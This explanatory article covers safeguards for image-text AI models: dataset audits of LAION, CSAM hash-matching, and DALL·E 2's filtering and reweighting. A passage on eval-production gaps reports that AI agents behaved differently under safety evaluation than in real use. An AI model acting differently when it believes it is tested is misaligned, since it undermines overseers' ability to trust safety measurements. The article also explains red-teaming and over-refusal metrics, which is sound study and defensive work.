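# Safeguards for releasing multimodal AI models trained on web images and text

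## What models learn from web images, and where safeguards can be placed

Multimodal AI models work with more than one kind of data, most often pictures and text. Some describe a photograph or answer questions about it, while others make or edit a picture to match a written request. Developers train them on hundreds of millions to billions of captioned pictures from the public web, which contains pornography, images of abuse, hateful captions and skewed portrayals of who works as a nurse and who works as an engineer. Safeguards are measures developers take to reduce the harm a model does with what it has learned from such material. Developers can clean the data, train the model further, test it before release, or check its inputs and outputs while people use it.

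### Collecting image-text pairs

Each training example is an image-text pair, which consists of a picture and the caption or alt-text that accompanies it on a web page. Alt-text is a short description in the page's code that browsers show when a picture fails to load and screen readers read aloud to blind users. Site owners have written billions of these descriptions for their own purposes, so developers get labelled pictures without paying anyone to label them.

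*LAION-5B* (Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues, 2022) describes how the team built what was then the largest public collection. They started from Common Crawl, a web archive whose recent snapshots each covered around 3 billion pages. They searched the pages' code for pictures with alt-text, detected the language of the text and downloaded the pictures. They then discarded pairs with fewer than five characters of text or less than 5 KB of image data. A CLIP model (explained below) scored how well each remaining text fitted its picture, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match, and the team discarded English pairs that scored below 0.28 and all others below 0.26. This step removed about 90% of some 50 billion candidates and left just under 6 billion.

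Nobody can inspect a collection of that size by eye, because looking at one image-text pair every second, without sleeping, would take about 185 years. The score used for most of the selection measures only whether the text and image match, so a pornographic image with an accurate caption passes as easily as a landscape does.

### Three kinds of model

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, consists of two networks, an image encoder and a text encoder, which each turn their input into a vector (a long list of numbers). *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) describes how it was trained on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. The training aims to make the vectors for a picture and its caption point the same way, as measured by cosine similarity. For vectors u and v, this is u·v / (|u| |v|), which is 1 when they point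 in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

The method goes by the name of contrastive training, because the model learns from wrong pairings as well as right ones. A batch of N pairs allows N² combinations of picture and text, of which N are real. Training raises the cosine similarity of the N real pairs and lowers that of the other N² − N. For picture i the quantity to minimise is

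−log [ exp(s_ii/τ) / Σ_k exp(s_ik/τ) ]

where s_ik is the similarity between picture i and text k, and τ is a number that sets how heavily the closest wrong answers count. A mirror-image term does the same for each text against all the pictures. Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768 pairs, so each training step set those pairs against more than a billion false combinations. The finished model needs no fixed list of categories. To classify a picture, a user compares its vector with those of several descriptions and takes the nearest. But nearness here reflects which words people on the web have put beside which pictures, insults and clichés included, and other systems inherit it when developers use CLIP to filter their data or build it in as a component.

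A vision-language model takes pictures and text as input and answers in text. *From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026) divides such a model into a visual encoder, a language model and a mechanism that connects them. LLaVA, introduced in *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023), has about the simplest connection possible. A CLIP encoder converts the picture into a grid of vectors, and a projection layer, a single matrix of trainable numbers, converts each one into a vector of the same length as those the language model uses for words. The language model, Vicuna, then processes the converted picture and the user's question as one sequence and writes its answer piece by piece, based on the picture, the question and what it has written so far. This design affects safety because the language model retains everything it learned from text before it processed any pictures, and because a harmful request can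 arrive in the picture as well as in the words.

Image generators, such as DALL·E and Stable Diffusion, produce a picture from a text prompt. They learn a probability distribution that describes which pictures are likely, given the words in the prompt. In the notation of *An Introduction to Vision-Language Modeling* (Bordes, Pang and colleagues, 2024), the standard way to learn a distribution is to choose the parameters θ that minimise the average of −log p_θ(x) over examples x from the training data. A model does well on this measure when it gives high probability to pictures like those it trained on. The exact calculation is infeasible because it would involve every possible picture, so developers use approximations. Stable Diffusion, for example, learns to remove noise from pictures. To generate a new one, it starts from pure noise and removes the noise step by step, guided by the prompt.

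The training objective rewards a model for matching the data as they are. If nine in ten pictures captioned "nurse" show women, a generator that matches the data perfectly will draw a woman nine times in ten for that caption. A picture that occurs 500 times in the data counts 500 times in the average that the objective measures.

### The harms at issue

Sexual images are the most discussed harm, and the most serious are illegal. Possessing child sexual abuse material (CSAM) is a crime in most countries. Non-consensual intimate imagery shows real people, mostly women, in sexual scenes they never agreed to. NIST, the US standards agency, noted in a 2024 report on synthetic content that models are more likely to be able to produce either kind of image if their training data contain it.

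Models learn hateful text from captions and can reproduce it as insulting descriptions or illustrated propaganda. They also learn stereotypes, which take two forms that call for different remedies. Representation bias means that one group appears more often than another by default, as when the prompt "a person" yields mostly white men. Association bias ties a group to particular jobs, traits or settings. Image generators can also memorise training pictures and sometimes reproduce them almost exactly, which matters if a picture shows a private person or belongs to an artist. Pictures with many copies in the data are the most likely to be reproduced.

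The last harm, help with harmful tasks, depends less on harmful images in the training data. A vision-language model can learn from ordinary, useful material to identify laboratory equipment in a photograph and explain its use, and it can then do so for a student or a poisoner.

### One request and four places for a safeguard

When a user uploads a photograph of a colleague and asks an image generator to show her undressed, the developer has already had three opportunities to affect the result.

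The earliest place to put a safeguard is the training data. Data filtering removes items before the model learns from them, usually with a classifier that scores each picture or caption. A generator trained on almost no nudity may be unable to draw a convincing naked body, regardless of who asks or how they phrase the request, and users cannot simply switch this safeguard off. Filtering is limited in principle, however, because models can combine concepts they learned separately, which NIST calls compositional generation. A generator could make a sexual image of a woman who appears only fully clothed in the training data if it learned nudity from other images. The same reasoning applies to children. Classifiers also make errors, and a strict one discards medical pictures and paintings along with pornography. Filtering also does little to prevent harmful tasks that rely on harmless knowledge.

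The next place for a safeguard is the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Safety fine-tuning is further training on examples of the wanted behaviour, such as declining harmful requests. It can teach a vision-language model to refuse in words. An image generator on its own produces no text, so developers adjust its weights to make it less able to draw a particular concept or to change what it draws by default. De-biasing, which makes a model depict or treat groups of people less unequally, can involve changing the weights, the data or the prompt. Fine-tuning can address harms that no data filter could isolate, but it tends to change the model's responses without removing the underlying ability. If the model is open-weight, meaning that anyone can download, run and alter its weights, someone else can train the safe behaviour away.

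In red-teaming before release, testers deliberately try to make the system produce harmful output. Their findings protect people only if the developer changes the data, the weights or a filter in response. NIST adds that these tests tend to focus on known weaknesses and that small developers may not be able to afford them. The law also hinders testing for child sexual abuse material (CSAM), since a successful test could produce an illegal image. As of NIST's report, US companies had no immunity for such testing.

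Only the filters act on the request. An input filter checks it before generation. The simplest kind is a list of forbidden words, which works badly for words with both innocent and harmful senses. A trained classifier can assess the text and any uploaded photograph together. An output filter checks the finished picture before the user sees it, so it can catch harm that the wording did not suggest. Commercial services combine these checks, as OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) describes for its own product. Developers can update a filter without retraining the model, which makes filters the quickest way to respond to a new form of abuse. However, filters protect only where the developer runs the system, because someone who has downloaded a model can often leave them out. A classifier also cannot tell from a picture whether the person shown consented, because the picture could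 look the same either way.

### Measuring a safeguard

In a hypothetical test set of 1,000 requests, 100 are harmful and 900 are harmless. An input filter blocks 135 requests, 90 harmful and 45 harmless. The other 865 reach the model, which declines 4 of the 10 remaining harmful requests and mistakenly declines 27 harmless ones.

| Measure | Definition | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | Harmful requests flagged, out of all harmful requests | 90 of 100 = 90% |
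| Precision | Harmful requests flagged, out of all requests flagged | 90 of 135 = 67% |
| False positive rate | Harmless requests flagged, out of all harmless requests | 45 of 900 = 5% |
| Attack success rate | Harmful requests answered, out of all harmful requests | 6 of 100 = 6% |
| Over-refusal | Harmless requests blocked or declined, out of all harmless requests | 72 of 900 = 8% |

The top three measures describe the filter alone and the other two describe the whole system. The same arithmetic applies to a data filter, which screens pictures instead of requests.

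Recall means little by itself, since a filter that flagged everything would score 100%. Most classifiers give each item a score, and the developer picks the threshold above which the filter blocks. A lower threshold catches more harmful requests but also more innocent ones. Some studies of detectors for AI-made content therefore hold the false positive rate at a very low level, such as 0.01%, and report the recall at that setting. NIST links this practice to the damage a false accusation can do. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025) addresses the trade-off by reporting two figures. "not_unsafe" is the share of test cases in which the system produced nothing that broke the rules, and "not_overrefuse" is the share of permitted requests that it did not refuse. On a test set of only harmful requests, the attack success rate is 100% minus "not_unsafe".

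### Adversarial tests and ordinary use

One-tenth of the example's test set is harmful because its makers chose that proportion. Suppose that in ordinary use only one request in 1,000 is harmful. A million requests then contain 1,000 harmful and 999,000 harmless ones. If recall and the false positive rate stay the same, the filter flags 900 of the harmful requests and 49,950 of the harmless ones, so its precision drops from 67% to under 2%. The attack success rate of 6% is the chance that a harmful request gets a harmful answer. At that rate, the service gives 60 harmful answers per million requests, so it does harm in 0.006% of all requests.

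Real test sets differ even more from ordinary use because their makers look for hard cases. For the system card of GPT-5.6, a 2026 language model, OpenAI built its test around conversations that earlier models had handled poorly, after an older, easier set could no longer be used to distinguish between models. OpenAI warned that the resulting error rates do not represent average traffic, and it gives a similar warning about the image prompts in its ChatGPT Images tests. A new model can therefore score worse on this year's test than its predecessor did on last year's without being less safe, so scores are comparable only between systems tested on the same prompts.

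Models may also behave differently in tests than in real use. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six OpenAI models working as agents on long tasks. All six did worse in safety evaluations than in comparable real situations. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the purpose of the evaluation raised or lowered its score substantially, depending on whether the stated purpose was true. The experiment tested agents, so the gap may differ in size for image systems, but the result is a reason to doubt that models always behave more safely in tests than in real use.

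*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to estimate, before release, how often a new model will fail in ordinary use. The method takes conversations that users had with an earlier model, removes identifying details, and has the new model write the next reply. Outside researchers don't have such records, so OpenAI also tried the method with WildChat, a public collection of chat logs, on kinds of failure whose real frequencies spanned four orders of magnitude. Ninety-five percent of the predictions fell within a factor of about 11 of the true rate, which is close enough to distinguish a one-in-a-thousand failure from a one-in-a-million failure but too coarse to rank two similar models.

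Very rare failures still matter at the scale of these services. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026), people create 4 billion images a week with its tools, so a failure rate of one in a million would mean 4,000 harmful images a week. A replay of 100,000 past conversations would probably contain no such failure, so testers who want to find one before release have to search for it with adversarial prompts.

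## LAION-5B: auditing and cleaning a public dataset

Most companies keep their training data secret, so much of the evidence about what web-scraped image-text pairs contain comes from LAION's public datasets. *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (2026) recounts that Christoph Schuhmann, a high school teacher, founded LAION as a German non-profit in 2021. OpenAI had never released the 400 million pairs it used to train CLIP, and LAION first aimed to produce an open equivalent.

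### How LAION built the datasets

LAION released LAION-400M in the late summer of 2021. The dataset held 413,871,335 image-text pairs from pages that Common Crawl had archived between 2014 and 2021, and LAION kept only pairs with a CLIP similarity of at least 0.3. LAION also used CLIP to give each image a safety tag of "UNLIKELY", "UNSURE" or "NSFW" ("not safe for work", which mostly means pornographic).

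LAION-5B followed in 2022 with 5.85 billion pairs, including 2.32 billion in its English part, LAION-2B-en. LAION had by then lowered the similarity threshold slightly. Knowing Machines, a research project on training data, calculated that a threshold 0.01 higher would have removed 937,489,831 pairs, or 16% of the dataset.

Schuhmann and colleagues replaced the three tags with a score from 0 (safe) to 1 (unsafe), which a purpose-built classifier computed from each picture's CLIP vector. The classifier flagged 3% of the images. The team tried to filter out illegal content but left pornographic and offensive pairs in the dataset with their scores, so that researchers could study them and each user could decide what to drop. They recommended LAION-5B for academic research only, but developers trained widely used image generators, including Stable Diffusion, on parts of it.

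Both datasets contain links to images on the web, along with each image's caption and scores, but not the images themselves. Anyone who wants to train a model runs a program that downloads the images from their original sites.

### The 2021 audit

LAION released a search tool along with LAION-400M, and users soon complained that harmless queries brought up pornography. In September 2021, Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe tested the tool for their paper *Multimodal datasets* (2021). Searches for words such as "Aunty", "Asian", "Nigerian", "big" and "small" returned images from pornographic sites, including images of rape. Searches for "CEO" or "terrorist" returned stereotyped images.

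The search tool ran on CLIP, so these results could have reflected CLIP's associations as much as the contents of the dataset. To separate the two, the auditors searched the captions directly for three words and counted how many of the matching pairs had a term such as "porn" or "sex" in the caption or web address. The share was 34% of 34,516 pairs for "Desi" (a word for people and things from South Asia), 28% of 37,769 for "Latina" and 16% of 16,766 for "Nun". LAION's safety tag had missed most of the 11,782 suspect "Desi" pairs, marking 9,327 as "UNLIKELY" and only 164 as "NSFW".

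These percentages are rough. Some of the pairs tagged "UNLIKELY" may have been harmless, because the list of suspect terms included "adult" and "hot", and "hot" would have caught "photo" and "hotel" if the check also matched parts of words. The percentages also can't be applied to the whole dataset, because the three search words were chosen for having produced pornography. But the search results clearly show that the material was there. The auditors also noticed that many harmless pictures had obscene or insulting captions, a problem that better image tags could not solve.

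### Hateful captions in the larger dataset

In *Into the LAION's Den*, Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues (2023) measured that problem and tested whether it grew with the dataset. LAION distributes LAION-400M in 32 files and LAION-2B-en in 128. The team drew 100,000 captions from each file, for samples of 3.2 million and 12.8 million. They ran these through pysentimiento, an open-source language classifier that estimates how likely a text is to be hateful, to target particular people and to be aggressive.

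Their measure, the Hate Content Rate, is the percentage of captions that score above a chosen threshold P:

HCR(P) = 100 × (captions scoring above P) / (captions sampled)

In the main comparison, a caption counted if any of its three scores exceeded 0.5. The rate was 0.298% for LAION-400M (95% confidence interval 0.292% to 0.304%) and 0.344% for LAION-2B-en (0.341% to 0.347%). Comparing these rates directly gives a rise of 15%. The published figure of about 12% is more conservative because it compares the lower bound for LAION-2B-en with the upper bound for LAION-400M. LAION-2B-en also had the higher rate at every other threshold the team tried. The rates imply about 1.2 million such captions in the full LAION-400M dataset and about 8 million in the full LAION-2B-en dataset.

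The difference is real, but dataset size may not be its cause. LAION loosened the CLIP threshold between the two releases, which Birhane and colleagues suggest as one explanation. They also suggest that the larger crawl may have drawn on worse parts of the web. Comparing two datasets cannot separate these explanations. The confidence intervals also account only for sampling error, not for the classifier's mistakes. For example, Pysentimiento gave a hatefulness score of 0.902 to a political headline about immigrants and taxes that many readers would call slanted rather than hateful.

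The same study shows that filtering on images alone is not enough. If a user drops every picture with an unsafe score of 0.5 or more, as LAION recommended, the share of captions that are probably hateful falls only from 0.344% to 0.24%, so roughly two-thirds of the hateful captions remain. Captions on flagged pictures were far more likely to be hateful (about 6%), but flagged pictures are a small part of the dataset, and the image classifier does not process text. The team found captions about sexual violence against women beside inoffensive photographs. They recommended filtering on both image and text, and publishing the raw scores so that someone building a model for children's stories can choose a stricter cut-off than someone making stock photos. They also warned that filters can erase the languages and experiences of marginalised groups.

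An earlier version of the study, *On Hate Scaling Laws for Data-Swamps* (Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues, 2023), also compared two CLIP models of identical design, one trained on LAION-400M and the other on LAION-2B-en. The team gave them 597 photographs of faces and eight possible labels, including "human being" and "criminal". The LAION-400M model labelled 14% of the Black men "criminal", and the LAION-2B-en model labelled 77%. For Black women the share rose from 21% to 41%. A comparison of two models cannot show that hateful captions caused the change. Accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, rose by 1.5 percentage points, so a developer who checked only that score would have seen an improvement.

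### The Stanford investigation

None of these audits established whether the datasets linked to CSAM. US law forbids most researchers from searching for it or viewing it, even to confirm a suspicion. In September 2023 David Thiel, chief technologist of the Stanford Internet Observatory, began a search designed so that he would not view any of the images.

It relied mainly on hash matching. A hash is a short code computed from an image file and used to identify it. Child protection organisations compile lists of hashes of pictures that their analysts have confirmed as abuse, and others can check their own files against these lists without seeing the originals. Cryptographic hashes, such as MD5 and SHA, identify exact copies, because changing a single pixel produces a completely different code. Perceptual hashes, such as Microsoft's PhotoDNA, give similar codes to pictures that look alike,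 so they still work after someone resizes or recompresses an image.

Thiel (2023), in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, combined both kinds with other methods. He described the steps in an interview with Hendrix (2023), *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*. The PhotoDNA service accepted about five queries a second by default, so checking all of LAION-5B would have taken about 37 years. Thiel therefore used LAION's own unsafe scores to pick the entries most likely to contain CSAM. The team sent those links to PhotoDNA, which fetched and checked the images. The team then passed the matches to the Canadian Centre for Child Protection (C3P), whose staff may legally look at such material. The Register's *Study uncovers presence of CSAM in popular AI training dataset* (2023) reports that the team examined more than 32 million entries.

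The team then looked for more images similar to each confirmed one. CLIP vectors place pictures on similar themes close together, so the team checked each match's nearest neighbours. In one segment of the dataset, according to MediaPost's *AI Data Trained On Models Containing Child Sexual Abuse*, 27 matches led to 2,773 candidates, of which 1,954 were still online. PhotoDNA found 88 more matches among them, representing 43 different images, some with up to eight copies. To find images that weren't on any list, the team used a classifier from the child safety group Thorn and sent its top results to C3P. Finally, they compared exact hashes stored with the dataset against a list from the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC).

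404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse* (2023) reported that the search produced 3,226 suspected instances, of which outside experts confirmed 1,008. That is about one in 5.8 million entries. The true number is almost certainly higher, because about 30% of the links that the team checked were dead, hash lists are incomplete, and abuse images that LAION's classifier had scored as safe were unlikely to be checked. Thiel told Hendrix his gut feeling was that the true number was two to five times the number found.

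The effect of such a small share on a model is harder to determine. The Stanford report, as quoted by 404 Media, accepts that a model could generate abuse images without training on any, but concludes that real ones in the training data probably still have some influence. Repeated copies of an image are a particular concern because they can reinforce a specific victim's likeness.

### Re-LAION-5B

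LAION (2023) withdrew its datasets on 19 December 2023, the day before Stanford published the report. It released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, on 30 August 2024. To clean the dataset, it obtained 14 million hashes from C3P, 2.2 million from the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British organisation that finds and removes abuse images, and 3,114 from Thiel. LAION had computed hashes of the dataset's images in early 2023 to guard against tampering, so it could check for matches without opening any links, even for images whose links were dead.

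LAION (2024) reports 1,129 matches from the C3P list, 18 from the IWF list and 1,714 from Thiel's hashes. LAION removed all the matching links, which it says total 2,236, presumably after subtracting overlaps. The gap between the C3P and IWF results suggests that the number of matches depends heavily on whose list a developer uses. Human Rights Watch had also reported 399 links that might expose private information about children, and LAION removed the links that matched these.

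Nearly all the matches had unsafe scores above 0.95, so for the "research" version LAION also removed every pair that scored above 0.95 and had suspicious keywords in its caption, about 65 million pairs. The "research-safe" version leaves out all pairs scoring above 0.45, about 176 million, to remove most pornography. LAION reports that Re-LAION-5B has 5,526,641,167 pairs, down from 5.85 billion, but the cuts it describes account for only part of that drop.

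LAION's figure of 2,236 links to suspected CSAM is an upper bound only on live links to images that the partner organisations knew about in July 2024 and that matched exactly. It does not cover images that nobody had reported, or altered copies of known ones. LAION therefore goes too far in calling it an upper bound on all links to suspected CSAM and in saying that it refutes claims of many thousands. Stanford counted about a thousand more suspected instances. The broad cut by unsafe score probably protects users of Re-LAION-5B from unknown material more than the hash lists do.

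| Method | What it can find | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Exact hash (MD5, SHA) | Identical copies of listed images, including dead links if someone saved the hash | Copies with any change, and all unlisted images |
| Perceptual hash (PhotoDNA) | Listed images, even after small changes | Unlisted images, and images that are no longer online to check |
| Nearest-neighbour search | Candidates that resemble a confirmed image | Images unlike any confirmed one |
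| Classifier | Probable abuse images that are on no list | Images it scores wrongly; people must confirm the rest |

The results of hash matching also go out of date. An image that wasn't on any list in July 2024 may have been on one a month later, so a dataset needs rechecking as the lists grow. The same delay helps to explain why known abuse images were still on ordinary websites for LAION to collect. Thiel told Hendrix that many platforms check images only at upload, so an image stays up if it was uploaded before the checks began or before its hash was added to the list.

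### Copies and trained models

By the time LAION withdrew LAION-5B, people around the world had downloaded the list, and many had downloaded the images. LAION could delete its own files and ask others to delete theirs, but it could not change their copies. The Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* points out that no central authority hosts the data.

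Thiel had worried that publishing a cleaned list would let anyone find the links to illegal images by comparing it with the original. The broad cut was partly a response to this risk, since it hides 2,236 links among tens of millions of others, about one in 29,000 in the "research" version. LAION therefore encourages owners of old copies to make the comparison themselves and delete everything missing from the new list, but this cleans only the copies whose owners choose to do it.

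Deleting a link from the dataset does not change the weights of a model already trained on it. A developer who wants a model free of the deleted pictures' influence has to train a new one on clean data, and people who have downloaded the old model can keep using it. Thiel told Hendrix that most of the harm lay in the models rather than the datasets, and he wanted platforms to stop distributing versions of Stable Diffusion 1.5 that lacked safety measures. The company Runway removed that model from the sharing platform Hugging Face around the time Re-LAION-5B appeared, according to PetaPixel's *Major AI Image Dataset is Back Online After Being Pulled Over CSAM* (2024).

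### Newer datasets and newer audits

DataComp CommonPool was released in April 2023 as a follow-up to LAION-5B, with which it overlaps substantially. It has 12.8 billion image-text pairs. Its makers removed pairs that classifiers had flagged as unsafe and supplied software that blurs faces by default. Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025) audited the dataset for personal information in *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*. They found credit card and passport numbers, and estimated that at least 136,000 images show people's résumés and that the blurring tool misses real faces in at least 100 million images. The face detector found about 91% of faces in the makers' own test, but that rate still leaves many faces unblurred across billions of images. Users can also switch the blurring off. People had downloaded DataComp's datasets 2.2 million times by the time of the audit.

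Researchers are still finding new problems in LAION-400M, the oldest of these collections. *Privacy in Image Datasets* (2026) describes searching it for pregnancy ultrasounds and automatically reading the text printed on them to find names, places, dates and phone numbers. A caption filter would miss these details because they are part of the image. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) describes labels for the people in the entire dataset, so auditors no longer have to rely on samples or captions.

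Some developers now replace alt-text with captions written by a model. This could remove hateful captions in one step, but it creates a privacy problem. *A Matched-Budget Audit Framework for Recaptioned Image-Text Supervision Distributions* (2026) warns that the model used for its new captions copies any legible text, so a name or contact detail that was visible only in the image can end up in the caption.

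### The dispute over open data

LAION argues that open datasets are safer because anyone can inspect them, report faults and help correct them. The history of its own datasets supports this, since every audit described above depended on public data, and OpenAI's collection for CLIP has never had a comparable audit. Many of LAION's critics agree. Thiel told Hendrix that he suspected closed models had the same problem to varying degrees, and that their training data should be open to audit too. Birhane and colleagues also call access to datasets essential.

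Critics object that LAION released the data first and checked it later. Thiel, quoted by PetaPixel, said that a scrape of the whole internet should have stayed within a research operation unless it received much more rigorous attention. LAION could have consulted a child safety organisation before release and, in Thiel's view, filtered out every known abuse image. Instead, it relied on CLIP and a set of keywords, including "underaged", a legal concept that an image model is poorly suited to recognising. 404 Media reported that LAION's lead engineer had acknowledged in a public chat in 2021 that there was "no guarantee" the filters had caught everything. Birhane and colleagues note that auditing a dataset takes more work than assembling it, and that the auditing usually falls to researchers with few resources.

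LAION learned of Stanford's findings from a journalist one day before publication, although the researchers had known of the problem for weeks or months. LAION says it could have withdrawn the links sooner if it had been told earlier.

The evidence suggests that openness let outsiders find the faults but did not prevent them. The first audit appeared within weeks of LAION-400M's release, yet LAION published a dataset fourteen times larger the next year without checking it against hash lists of known abuse images. Researchers found such images in it only after companies had trained models on it. A developer could check the data against these lists before letting outsiders examine it.

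Bloomberg's *Amazon Discovered Child Sex Abuse Content in AI Training Data* (2026) reports that in 2025 Amazon found hundreds of thousands of items of suspected CSAM in data it had gathered for AI training, and removed them before training its models. All of Amazon's reports came from hash matches with known material, according to a post at Stanford's Center for Internet and Society. The total can't be used to estimate how common such images are, because Amazon has not published the size of the collection and, according to NewsX, tends to over-report. Amazon also has not told child safety officials where the images came from, information that could help police find victims. It told Engadget (*Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data*) that it had warned NCMEC in 2024 that its reports would not contain enough information to act on.

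## DALL·E 2: filtering training images and correcting the bias this caused

OpenAI introduced the image generator DALL·E 2 in 2022. Unlike LAION, OpenAI cleaned its training data before anyone trained a model on it. The company has not released the data, which consists of hundreds of millions of captioned images from the internet. But it published a detailed account of how it removed violent and sexual images, corrected a bias that the removal caused, and deleted near-copies so that the model would not reproduce them.

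### Building the filter

The team trained two image classifiers, one for graphic violence and one for sexual content, using a method it had already used for GLIDE, an earlier OpenAI image generator. It specified what belonged in each category and gathered a few hundred positive and negative examples of each. These could not cover the variety of images on the web, so the team used active learning, in which the current version of a classifier helps choose the images people label next.

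To reduce false alarms, the team had people label the images the classifier flagged. The team set the threshold low enough to catch nearly every harmful image, along with many harmless ones. Most of the flagged images were harmless, so the labels provided examples of the classifier's errors, and the labellers had to look at fewer disturbing pictures. This step could not find harmful images that the classifier missed, because nobody looked at the images it had not flagged.

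To find the kinds of harmful images the classifier tended to miss, the team trained hundreds of versions of it, each on a different portion of the labelled data, and tested each version on the portion it had not seen. They then used a nearest-neighbour search to find unlabelled images that resembled the missed ones, and people labelled these as well.

Finally, the team ran the classifiers over the whole dataset with a threshold that favoured recall over precision. OpenAI reasoned that it could add data later to teach a model something new, but that making a model forget would be much harder. The filters removed about 5% of the dataset, or at least ten million images. Most of these did not break OpenAI's content policy, so precision was below 50%. OpenAI gave no figure for recall, so outsiders don't know how many violent and sexual images remained.

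### Fewer women

To test the filters, OpenAI trained two GLIDE models with identical settings, one on the unfiltered data and one on the filtered data. When prompted for explicit or graphic content, the filtered model generally produced less explicit and less graphic images, but OpenAI did not publish a measurement of the difference. The team did not expect filtering to also increase the share of men in images for the prompt "a ceo". The unfiltered model drew more men than women, and the filtered model drew men almost exclusively.

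OpenAI suggested two causes. Women may appear in sexualised pictures more often than men, so even an accurate filter would remove more pictures of women. This is plausible because the 2021 audit of LAION-400M found that searches for ordinary words describing women returned pornography. The classifiers may also have been biased, flagging harmless pictures of women more often than harmless pictures of men.

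*Auditing Image-based NSFW Classifiers for Content Filtering* (Leu, Nakashima and Garcia, 2024) found this second kind of bias in three widely used classifiers by running each on thousands of harmless photographs of people. The classifier that LAION supplied with LAION-5B did worst. On photographs gathered automatically from the web, it wrongly flagged 18.5% of those showing women and 0.66% of those showing men. On a more carefully assembled collection, the rates were 5.1% and 0.8%. The women were mostly playing sports, eating or posing for the camera, and masking parts of the images showed that the women's faces influenced the score most. The other two classifiers had much smaller gaps, so the size of the bias depends on the classifier, and OpenAI's own has had no such audit. Quality filters can also skew data. *Who's in and who's out?* (2024) found that CLIP-based ones disproportionately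 exclude data relating to women, LGBTQ+ people and non-Western regions.

OpenAI measured the effect across the whole dataset by counting selected words in the captions before and after filtering. Although the filters had examined only the images, "woman" became 14% less frequent in the captions and "man" 6% less frequent.

These figures imply that the ratio of "woman" to "man" fell by about 8.5%, which seems too little to explain why the generated pictures of chief executives went from mostly men to almost all men. The filter may have removed pictures of women in business at a higher rate than pictures of women in general, or the model may have exaggerated an imbalance in its data. The word counts cannot distinguish between these explanations.

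### Reweighting the remaining images

OpenAI made some of the remaining images count for more during training, because putting the removed images back would have undone the filter. It illustrated this with a dataset that is half cats and half dogs. If the dataset has 100 images of each, and a filter removes 50% of the cats and 75% of the dogs, then 50 cats and 25 dogs remain, and a model trained on them would draw too many cats. Multiplying the training loss (the error that training reduces) by 2 for every dog image has the same effect as including each one twice, which restores the balance.

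Real images do not come sorted into cats and dogs, so the team needed a way to compute a weight for any image. It trained another classifier on equal numbers of images drawn from the unfiltered and filtered datasets, and had it estimate which dataset each image came from. Let p_u(x) be how common images like x are in the unfiltered data, and p_f(x) how common they are in the filtered data. With equal numbers drawn from each, Bayes' rule gives

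P(unfiltered | x) = p_u(x) / [p_u(x) + p_f(x)]

and the corresponding expression for P(filtered | x) has p_f(x) on top. Dividing one by the other cancels the denominators:

w(x) = P(unfiltered | x) / P(filtered | x) = p_u(x) / p_f(x)

Images of this kind make up a share p_f(x) of the filtered data. Multiplying that share by the weight gives p_u(x), their share before filtering. If the classifier assigns an image a 0.8 probability of coming from the unfiltered set, its weight is 0.8/0.2 = 4.

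Dogs make up 1/2 of the unfiltered data and 1/3 of the filtered data, so their weight is 1.5. Cats make up 1/2 and 2/3, so their weight is 0.75. Each dog image therefore counts twice as much as each cat image, as in OpenAI's example.

OpenAI deliberately kept this classifier weak by using a linear probe, a single layer of trainable numbers, on top of a small CLIP model. A more powerful classifier might have learned the filter's own rule, and the formula would then have given every surviving image the same weight, which corrects nothing. For example, if the filter keeps 95% of the data, each surviving image's share of the dataset grows by a factor of 1/0.95, so a perfect classifier would give each one a weight of 0.95. A weak classifier responds to broad categories, so it gives a harmless picture of a woman a higher weight because the filter removed some other pictures of women.

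### What the correction achieved

The team continued training its filtered model with the new image weights. On the prompts where the team had seen bias, the model's output came much closer to that of the unfiltered model. For a broader check, OpenAI repeated the word count, giving each caption its image's weight. "Woman" was now 1% less frequent than in the unfiltered data and "man" 1% more frequent. Most other words the team checked had also moved closer to their original frequencies.

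This is good evidence that the weights had the intended effect on the data, since they were computed from images alone but also corrected a measure based on text. But OpenAI calls the word count a proxy. Many captions of pictures of people mention no gender, and the team chose the words by hand. The total for "woman" can also return to its old level even if the share of women among pictures of executives does not. The count also doesn't measure the model's output, which is what users see.

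Even a perfect correction would remove only the association bias and representation bias that the filter added, leaving the bias already in the web data. The weights are meant to make the filtered data match the unfiltered distribution, and a model trained on that distribution already drew more men than women for "a ceo". OpenAI treated this original imbalance as a separate and harder problem.

Weights also don't restore the variety lost to filtering. If a filter removes three-quarters of the pictures of some subject, the weights make each remaining picture count as if the dataset held several copies of it.

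### Deleting near-copies

Copies in the training data can also cause a model to reproduce images exactly, as OpenAI had seen with predecessors of DALL·E 2. To measure how often this happened, OpenAI had a model generate images for 50,000 prompts taken from the training captions, sorted the results by similarity to the original images, and inspected the closest matches by hand. It found a few hundred true copies, a rate below 1%. Almost all were simple vector graphics, and every one had many near-duplicates in the training data. For example, the dataset might contain the same drawing of a clock showing many different times.

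Later experiments support the link between duplicates and copying. *From Modes to Memories* (2026) compared a small image generator trained on a standard dataset with the same model trained after 64 of the images had each been repeated between 2 and 800 times. Images with eight or more copies became fixed points, which the model kept returning to when it was applied repeatedly, while images that appeared once behaved like images the model had never seen. *Generalization of Diffusion Models Arises with a Balanced Representation Space* (2025) adds that a model can memorise the duplicated part of its data and still produce new images based on the rest. Removing duplicates should therefore stop most copying without changing how the model learns from the other images.

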